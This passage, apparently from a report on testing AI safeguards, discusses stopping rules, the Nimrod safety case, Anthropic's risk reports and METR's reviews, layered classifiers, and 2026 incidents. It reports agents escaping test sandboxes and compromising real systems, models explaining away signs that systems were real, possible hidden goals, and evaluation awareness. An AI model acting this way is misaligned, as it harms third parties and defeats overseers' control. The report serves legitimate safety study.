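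These calculations don't cover an attacker who adapts. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to approach the assistant, and one of them always works. A tester who picks an approach at random 300 times has a 74% chance of never finding it. The calculated bound of 1% is correct, because a random approach succeeds only 0.1% of the time. But a thief can try the approaches one after another until he finds the one that works, and then he and any thieves he tells can succeed every time.

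Counting whole attacks, each with a realistic amount of time and skill, makes more sense than counting single messages. If ten independent teams each spend a week trying to obtain someone else's medicine and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is about 26%. This bound is much weaker than 1%, but it applies to the right kind of attacker.

### Checking the results while testing continues

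Testers usually check the results every day and stop when they look good, instead of choosing a number of trials in advance, such as 300, and running them all. This makes testing more likely to end on a lucky streak, which an ordinary 95% bound doesn't account for.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a bound that remains valid however often testers look. It concerns the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The idea is a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that this probability is below some limit *u*. After each session, her money is multiplied by

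1 + λ(*u* − *x*)

where *x* is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of her bet. As long as the true probability is at least *u*, the game is not in her favour, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If she does reach $20, the testers can stop.

With *u* = 1% and λ = 1, each session without a new kind of failure increases her money by 1%. She reaches $20 after 302 such sessions, hardly more than the fixed test requires. But one new kind of failure takes away 99% of her money and raises the total she needs to about 765 sessions. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over many bet sizes and starting points.

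Their experiment used a data set of about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. Getting the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. When an AI judge did most of the checking, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

The method works because the probability of a new kind of failure can only fall as testers see more kinds, provided that the sessions keep coming from the same source. If that probability could change freely, past sessions would not help testers predict the next one. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the test sessions and real use, but testers don't know in advance how a thief will change his behaviour. The chain can therefore use this method for confused customers but not for thieves.

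### Rules for stopping

Four stopping rules are common or easy to propose, and each has a different weakness.

| Rule | What it offers | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at a fixed time | A known cost and release date | Findings may still be arriving at the deadline |
| Stop after a round without an accepted finding | Testing lasts longer for a worse design | A tired red team or a strict panel can produce a quiet round |
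| Stop when few flaws are estimated to remain | An attempt to count what everybody missed | Shared blind spots make the estimate too low |
| Stop when a named person accepts the residual risk | Somebody answers for the decision | That person may want the release too much |

Balesni and colleagues' procedure uses a version of the second rule, but a single round without serious findings is weak evidence that no serious flaws remain. If two remain and the red team has a 30% chance of finding each one in a round, it will miss both 49% of the time in one round and 24% of the time in two rounds in a row. The second round should have a new team, because the same people would probably overlook the same flaws.

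Cost provides another check. Let *q* be the probability that another round finds a serious flaw, *L* the harm that the flaw would do after release, and *C* the cost of the round, including the delay. The round is worth holding if

*qL* > *C*

If a round costs $20,000 and a serious flaw would do $500,000 in harm, the rounds should continue until *q*, the chance that the next one finds such a flaw, falls below 4%. The estimate of *q* will be rough, but making it requires people to explain why they expect the next round to find nothing.

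A time limit helps with planning the exercise, but reaching it is a poor reason to release the system. Before release, the pharmacy could require two rounds by different teams with no new findings, and a successful repeat test for every confirmed finding it has repaired. It should treat the capture-recapture estimate of the number of flaws as a minimum. Its chief pharmacist then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

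The person who accepts the remaining risks should sign a list of them, with the evidence for each, the date her acceptance expires and the events that would cancel it. Her signature means little on a general statement such as "The remaining risks are acceptable." She also needs the authority to refuse, and her bonus should not depend on the launch date.

### What should reopen the debate

Before the release, the chain should decide which changes would make its evidence out of date. These events should reopen the debate for the pharmacy's assistant:

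- The chain replaces the model, a filter or the ordering system, or changes the pharmacists' hours. McGregor and colleagues warn that even subtle changes in how the parts fit together can make a system unsafe.
- The assistant gets new users or a new task. In a care home, for example, one nurse might order medicines for 40 residents.
- Real use exceeds the test conditions, for instance when 400 unusual orders arrive in an hour and the designers tested 300.
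- A customer receives a wrong dose, or a pharmacist prevents one only by luck.
- Somebody breaks a similar safeguard at another company.
- New evidence supports a finding that the judges rejected.
- The chief pharmacist's acceptance expires, or she leaves the company.

When the system changes, the teams only need to repeat the debate for the claims affected by the change. If the chain changes the pharmacists' hours, the red team should re-examine the claims about human review but can leave the dose filter alone. A new model affects nearly every claim, because the refusal training is part of the model and the filters have to catch different mistakes.

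Some events require action before the teams can debate them. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, the pharmacist on duty should be able to switch off its answers about doses at once and leave the refill service running.

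## Challenge and reply before a release

The chief pharmacist can't attend every test, so she will base her decision mostly on what others have written. AI developers' closest equivalent to a design debate is also an exchange of documents. A developer argues in writing that its model is safe enough, reviewers write objections, and the developer revises the argument. Safety engineers have worked this way for decades, and one of their worst failures came when the objections were missing.

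### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that this safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He thought a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

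The Nimrod's safety review had all the roles a review needs. BAE Systems argued for safety, the Ministry's project team made the decision, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. But when BAE Systems presented its finished work in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it didn't tell its customer. QinetiQ hadn't read the reports properly and asked no searching questions. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years, and people who believe a system is already safe will treat its safety case as paperwork.

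### Leveson's criticism and the reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias. People with this bias look for evidence that supports a belief and explain away the rest. Engineers already try to convince themselves that what they build is safe, so Leveson wants safety analysts to look for ways in which it is unsafe.

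People find different evidence depending on whether they are defending a design or looking for ways it could cause harm. The pharmacy's designers, asked to defend their dose filter, will think of the 500 wrong answers it caught. An analyst asked to find out how a customer could come to harm might notice that somebody who asks about two medicines in separate conversations never gets a warning about taking them together.

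Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include Leveson's goal. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form, called "risk cases", that would make people think about danger. Goodenough and colleagues, like Bloomfield and Rushby, require the search for defeaters described in earlier sections. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as a "defensible" argument, a word that only makes sense if somebody attacks the argument. Critics also need a written argument to attack, because a developer that has never committed to one can change its reasons whenever a reason fails.

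This reply is convincing if somebody other than the designers looks for the defeaters, since designers may leave out the serious ones. The outsider has to read the evidence and insist on answers. The Nimrod had an outsider, and appointing one wasn't enough.

### Anthropic's pilot report

The AI company Anthropic tried such an exchange in 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing severe risks, required a written safety argument for future models above a certain level of ability. Opus 4 was below that level, so the exercise was practice. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible.

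The argument has three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The report then goes through nine ways sabotage could begin, such as tampering with safety research or copying the model out of the company, and explains why the risk from each is low.

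Bowman (2025), lead author of the safety case, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had planned a simpler argument with three independent pillars: the model can't commit catastrophic sabotage, it doesn't want to, and it wouldn't get away with it. None of the pillars was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can already do a fair amount of harm. The team also couldn't rule out a rare conversation that makes the model depart from its normal behaviour, and no leading developer had all the monitoring that the third pillar needed. The team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims instead.

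The blue team spent about six months writing its case. Most of the later work was asking people what would happen if the model misbehaved, who would notice and how fast they would respond. The team learned, for example, that an untracked problem with file permissions affected two or three of the nine pathways. A blue team can therefore find flaws just by writing its case.

The report was reviewed by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and has no financial relationship with Anthropic. The stress-testing team's leader explains in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the company's policy requires internal review. According to Bowman, this team had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

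| | Nimrod safety case | Anthropic's pilot | Design debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who argues for safety | BAE Systems | A team at Anthropic | The blue team |
| Who argues against | Nobody, in practice | Reviewers, who are free to agree | The red team, by assignment |
| Who decides | The Ministry's project team | Anthropic | Judges from neither side |
| What the critic sees | Reports it didn't read properly | The full report and some confidential evidence | The whole frozen design |
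| Changes during the exchange | Not applicable | Many, over about ten weeks | None |
| What becomes public | Nothing until the inquiry | The revised report, with some passages removed, and both reviews | Whatever the organisers decide |

The pilot also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4, which went on sale in May 2025. The report and its reviews appeared at the end of October. Anthropic estimated that automatic monitoring of most internal use, with the power to stop the model in rare cases, might cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. In a design debate, a red team would have pressed this point further and asked why staff should use the model before this monitoring was in place.

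### METR's objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection by its effect on the report's conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical one would probably overturn it. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant, 9 minor and no critical issues. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic conceded.

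The first significant issue concerns hidden goals. Anthropic argued that to plan a complex deception, Opus 4 would have to write out its reasoning, where people or monitoring programs would see it. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal may not be complex, because training could make it a habit that requires no reasoning.

METR raised a similar doubt about the behavioural tests, which was that Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing that it had, and behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The pharmacy's assistant could have the same problem if it learned to be more careful about doses when a question was phrased like a tester's.

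The last significant issue was that Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of future models, to be too complex for Opus 4. METR thought a current model might manage them if the company took no precautions.

Some of the minor issues are good examples of undercutting defeaters. Anthropic noted that users can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules and took this as a sign of limited ability. METR accepted the fact but saw almost no connection between being easy to trick and being bad at complex tasks. Anthropic also tested its auditors by training models to misbehave, and the auditors discovered what the models had been trained to do. METR pointed out that the planted behaviour was so common and so easy to trigger that finding it was little evidence that the auditors could find rarer or subtler kinds.

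### An answer that turned out to be wrong

Before assessing the argument, METR listed the assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. METR's most useful contribution came from this list. Several of the assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the text.

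Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It attributed the error to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It also said that working with METR had sped up changes in how it trains newer models.

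The questions worked as a written cross-examination that didn't require anyone to attack the model. The pharmacy's reviewer could likewise ask whether anyone had also used any of the 500 test answers to develop the filter. The project manager might honestly say no, and learn only after a second question that a programmer had copied 60 of them to fix a bug.

### Agreement for different reasons

Both reviewers accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk. But METR only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims, so it needed other grounds for accepting the estimate. It considered a serious hidden problem unlikely because earlier models hadn't shown one and Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

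The difference matters for the next model because limited ability stops being a reason for approval as models become more capable. Bowman already found that reason doubtful for simple forms of sabotage. If a panel approves the pharmacy's assistant because few customers use it yet, the record should say so. Otherwise the chain may think the judges trusted the filters.

Agreement between reviewers is also weak evidence that the review worked if they would have accepted the conclusion anyway, as with Kaur's silent red teams. The corrected answer about training is better evidence.

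In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they didn't endorse every concern and could have settled some disagreements with more time, but preferred to publish. Their announcement doesn't list the concerns they rejected, whereas a blue team has to concede or contest each finding.

Anthropic said it avoided the name "safety case" because it might imply that the company had reached a risk level set in advance, while a "risk report" only describes the existing level. Describing the existing level is more honest than claiming to meet a standard that nobody has set, but it gives a critic less to refute. Anthropic also said it couldn't agree on a precise probability for the risk. Judges can't score a description such as "very low" against what happens later, as they could a forecast of 2%.

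### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to a risk report for every model that advances the frontier. The next major report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after the model's launch in February 2026. The report had four general claims and eight pathways.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more critical than its predecessor. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Under the strict rule for defeaters, this doubt could have blocked the whole case. METR instead weighed all the evidence together, which is reasonable if the conclusion doesn't depend on that one claim, though a reader can't easily tell whether it does.

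METR's two major objections were that evaluation awareness might have distorted the tests and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence for that limit was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't trust to catch a dangerous new skill. METR also objected to the lack of predictions that could turn out false, such as a list of long tasks that the model would fail.

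METR admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but it wasn't available before the release. Relying on it also resembles believing that the Nimrod aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. METR's reasoning is more defensible because it stated the assumption and listed its other reasons, but a few weeks without an accident is a short record for judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

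Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers settled an objection or made it less serious. For example, METR was concerned that Anthropic's training tasks might have rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic described how it had scanned the tasks and admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them. People had then checked those tasks and found that they looked no worse than the rest, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

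In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at finishing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private reply, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model's real score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors too.

The review also found that the new report left out an assumption from Anthropic's pilot report. The pilot report had listed the assumptions under which it would cover later models, including that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. METR wanted the new report to treat this assumption as essential as well, because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker without it.

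METR had to review the text twice because it kept changing. METR (2026) expected the public report to end up resembling a version it had received on 3 March, and promised another update if later changes affected its opinion. In its review of that version, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it remained uncertain about hidden goals. Revision improved the argument, but readers now have to check which review applies to which text, a problem that a frozen design avoids.

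### Regular risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made regular risk reports a central part of it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month treats sabotage as one of several threats and reuses the claims about training and testing from the Opus 4.6 report. METR reviewed the part about AI systems that do AI research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on the confidential evidence from its earlier work on Opus 4.6. A returning reviewer has an advantage over a new panel each time because it can build on what it already knows.

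In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages over eleven months with models whose filters against biological weapons were switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewer can't tell from a written description of a filter whether it is running, so somebody has to check the live system.

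The August report also returned to subjects that METR had asked about a year earlier, during the pilot. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), has entries on two of them, grading pressure that reached the chain of thought and repeated training with transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour. The next reviewer should therefore test a promise to change a practice as they would any other claim.

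### Evidence before training

A review just before release comes too late if a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Meanwhile, it ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of how the model behaved.

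OpenAI also kept many tasks involving its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure systems. These decisions resemble a safety case for training, because work had to wait for evidence. But OpenAI set the standard and judged its own compliance. An outside critic would need to see the planned training run, the results of the smaller experiments, and the result that would have made OpenAI cancel the run.

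### Who chooses the reviewer

In its exchanges with reviewers, Anthropic picked the reviewer, controlled most of the access and made the decision. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the pilot review before publication. METR says this was meant to protect confidential information and that Anthropic changed nothing, but the arrangement still depended on Anthropic's restraint. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

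To check Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff privately. By the time it published, it had interviewed one person, who gave no substantially different account. Suppose an answer is wrong and 20% of the relevant staff know it. One interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 20% chance of reaching somebody who knows, while ten have a chance of

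1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Volunteers may be better informed than the average employee, or more loyal, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

A reviewer who hopes for another invitation may also soften its objections. METR's "uncertain" verdict and two major objections suggest that it didn't, but readers can't see any objections it left out. Some of METR's later terms were better. Participants in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, had no right to approve the text. METR still warned that the project wasn't designed to hold companies robustly to account.

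### The case for inside knowledge

A fully independent reviewer with no access would have done worse on the most important point. Anyone who read the pilot report could have doubted that the chain of thought was reliable, but to find out what had happened in training, METR needed a company that would answer its questions and then check its own answers. Anthropic's stress-testing team needed no permission to see the evidence, though its members work for the company whose argument they criticise. In the pharmacy, only one programmer knew about the setting that released orders after half an hour.

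An outsider can also work temporarily inside the company. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims about Opus 4.6. An Anthropic employee had initiated the project.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators as a regular practice. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could ask questions while a model is still in training and check whether a filter is switched on. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. But an evaluator who spends a year beside the designers may come to share their assumptions,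 much as the people around the Nimrod all took its safety for granted.

The pharmacy chain can give a reviewer access without controlling her review. A patients' organisation could choose the reviewer, and the chain could give her a desk, the frozen file and a programmer to answer questions. She would decide whom to interview and publish a list of any requests the chain refused. The chain could remove only patients' data and security details from her review. Before the launch, the chief pharmacist would have to answer each serious objection in writing, even when rejecting it.

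## What the exercises show about defence design

The same few weaknesses keep appearing in contests, outside reviews and AI developers' own accounts of what went wrong. A red team can look for each one by asking a single question about the written design, although answering it sometimes requires a test.

### Safeguards that fail together

To find safeguards that fail together, the red team can ask, "What one mistake would get past every layer?" Designers who haven't asked this tend to multiply. If three safeguards miss 10%, 20% and 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, the share of attacks that passes all three is

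0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 0.2%. Now suppose that 4% of attacks defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, while each safeguard's overall miss rate stays the same. Among the other 96% of attacks, the miss rates are then 6.25%, 16.7% and 6.25%, and the share that gets through is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 × 0.167 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.041

About 4.1% of attacks now succeed, roughly twenty times as many as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

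Testing the three safeguards separately can't show whether their misses are independent, since each one scores the same either way. Testers have to send the same attacks through each safeguard with the others switched off, and count the attacks that all three miss. Out of 1,000 attacks, they should expect two if the misses are independent and about 41 if they aren't. Money is better spent on the shared weakness than on a single safeguard. Halving the shared weakness cuts the total miss rate of 4.06% roughly in half, while halving the first safeguard's miss rate on the other 96% of attacks only lowers the total to 4.03%.

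The pharmacy's design has at least two weaknesses that each affect more than one safeguard. Someone with a second account can get past both the refill limit and the monitoring program, and someone with a stolen password can get past every safeguard on orders.

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of layered filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the questions a language model receives and another on its answers, to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success resulted from an error in the surrounding software,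 which let a little more of an answer through after the filter had flagged it.

Those filters were a prototype that refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues' later, more practical version refused over 95% of a set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the version with these modest increases, so a blue team that quoted the two results together would overstate its case.

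Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the two filters shared a gap, because neither judged an answer together with its question. They replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the whole exchange. This worked better but used more compute, so they put a lighter filter in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first check is a "probe", a small calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes. In the table, a flaw is high-risk if it yielded detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

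| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

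The savings in computing are clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than the falling rates suggest. If the final system were no more robust than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Questions and rewards also differed between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a single method that got past the third system on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

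A second layer of defence helps most when it depends on different information from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an external filter made less similar mistakes than two external filters of different sizes. The probe combined with one filter also stopped more attacks than the two filters combined, although the probe takes almost no compute to run.

Using varied defences means that more harmless requests are refused. If three filters each refuse 1% of harmless requests, and they refuse mostly different ones, together they refuse nearly 3%. Cunningham and colleagues limit this by combining the scores of the probe and the filter into one decision, so that once the probe has passed an exchange to the filter, neither can block it alone. This reduces protection somewhat, because a confident but wrong score from one can override a correct warning from the other.

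Even well-chosen layers need to be tested together. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that a layered pipeline stopped every attack in one set of tests but failed against most attacks designed with its layers in mind.

Safeguards can also depend on the same setting. According to The Next Web, a single setting turned off Anthropic's filters against biological weapons for its contractors. It also turned off the record of flagged conversations, so reviewers never saw what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic later searched the raw transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

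A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. Anthropic studied a case in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. One type of monitor, which reads that reasoning afterwards, would have missed the attack because it accepted the same explanation. At least one monitor should therefore judge only the model's actions. It will raise more false alarms because it can't see the innocent reasons for an odd action.

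### Alarms that people cannot handle

"How many alerts will you get in a day, and how many will be real?" is a question that designers can answer with arithmetic. Suppose a monitoring program reads 100,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are attacks. It detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The number of flags is

0.90 × 10 + 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,009

Only nine of these are real. Reading them all at three minutes each takes reviewers about 50 hours of work a day, and more than 99% are harmless. The program is 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

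Better detection barely helps the reviewers. If the program caught all ten attacks, they would find one more real alert among about a thousand false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 109 alerts, about one in twelve of them real, which would take less than six hours to review.

A second automatic check can have the same effect. If it discards 90% of the false alarms but keeps 95% of the correct flags, the reviewers again get about 109 flags. It also misses roughly one attack every two days, in addition to the one a day that the first check misses. The first check can flag more conversations because a flag no longer automatically leads to a refusal or a human review. In Anthropic's final system of filters, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, which refused only a small fraction of them.

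Anthropic faced a much larger version of the problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which an AI model then reviewed. Reading the flagged transcripts at three minutes each would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person, so using a model was the only practical choice. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others. Finding all four is encouraging, but four is a small number, and nobody knows how many incidents the model would miss.

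People also dismiss real alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automatic checks on the company's training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. Staff had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 faulty ones were arriving faster than the company could fix them or filter them out. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and returned those to use only after repairing them.

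Slowing the flow of work is disruptive, but sometimes it is the only real remedy. A less disruptive option is to make alerts harder to dismiss, for example by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person recheck a random sample. This takes up reviewers' time, so it works only if the designers have first reduced the number of alerts.

### Defences tested only against known attacks

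A blue team that reports a low failure rate should have to say who tried to break the safeguard after reading how it works. If nobody did, the rate only measures how well the safeguard stops existing attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

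The researchers tested each defence alone and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Their results therefore don't show how well the same defences would work as one layer of a pipeline, or against someone who spends only a few evenings on an attack. They do show that the original near-zero figures were poor evidence. The paper also points out that variants of simple, known attacks had already regularly broken image-recognition defences published at leading conferences.

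Tests of a model's own behaviour have the same limitation. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since built one, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network. A test based on the last accident also becomes a known test once designers start using it.

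Adaptive testing is expensive. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final set of filters, which would cost about $174,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and the pharmacy chain would have to pay again after any major repair. A fixed set of questions is a fair test of the dose filter if it resembles what real customers ask, so the chain can use adaptive testing only for the safeguards against thieves.

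### False assumptions about the boundary

Every pipeline has a boundary beyond which its designers assume the system can't act. The red team should ask how the designers know this and who last checked. In 2026, two leading developers found that they had been wrong about this boundary in their own test environments.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July that measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environments had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that gave them an indirect route to it. The claim that there was no direct connection was true, but it didn't follow that the models were isolated. An undercutting defeater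 is an objection to this kind of inference.

OpenAI now wants two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, and technical limits that stop a compromised service from opening new connections. These controls give researchers slower and narrower access to outside material, which some of them have to request case by case.

Anthropic's problem was a simpler one, a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran its test environments. Neither company knew that the environments had an open internet connection, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which began after OpenAI's announcement. The review found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems, and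 a later search found a fourth.

Anthropic at first considered these failures mainly operational because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated, but it later withdrew that view. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that its models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also said it had relied too heavily on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. Both the boundary and the model's judgement, which were separate safeguards, had failed.

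Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to state what is in scope. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake. In that situation, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

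It also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved (about 22%) made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task as intended had a reason to look for another way. Similarly, if the pharmacy's filter stops an honest patient with diabetes from reordering her insulin, she may learn to get around it by borrowing her husband's account.

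Designers can also draw the boundary too narrowly on paper. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out its contractor platforms, so the report's argument couldn't cover them. The pharmacy's blue team should list every route to the assistant, including the tablets in its shops, the call centre and a software supplier's demonstration copy.

### No plan for after a failure

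Designers put most of their effort into preventing failures, so the red team should ask them to assume that one has happened and explain who will notice, who can stop the system and how they will repair the damage.

OpenAI had several chances to react before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI gives the dates:

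- **Late May:** a team inside the company saw agents using the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests but advised that there was no need to stop them.
- **5 July:** after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service. They rebuilt it and closed the known gaps.
- **7 July:** the tests resumed, and agents found another way out the next day.
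- **11–13 July:** agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

The alarm in June worked, but OpenAI had no rule for when an alert must stop a test. The July repair was also too narrow, because it closed particular gaps but left the agents a similar route through the same service.

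OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most serious alerts. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, because staff are expected to pause even when they are unsure whether the alert is real. The company is also building tools to stop tests across the organisation, and deciding in advance who may order a pause and who may approve a restart. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so this is another test against a known attack.

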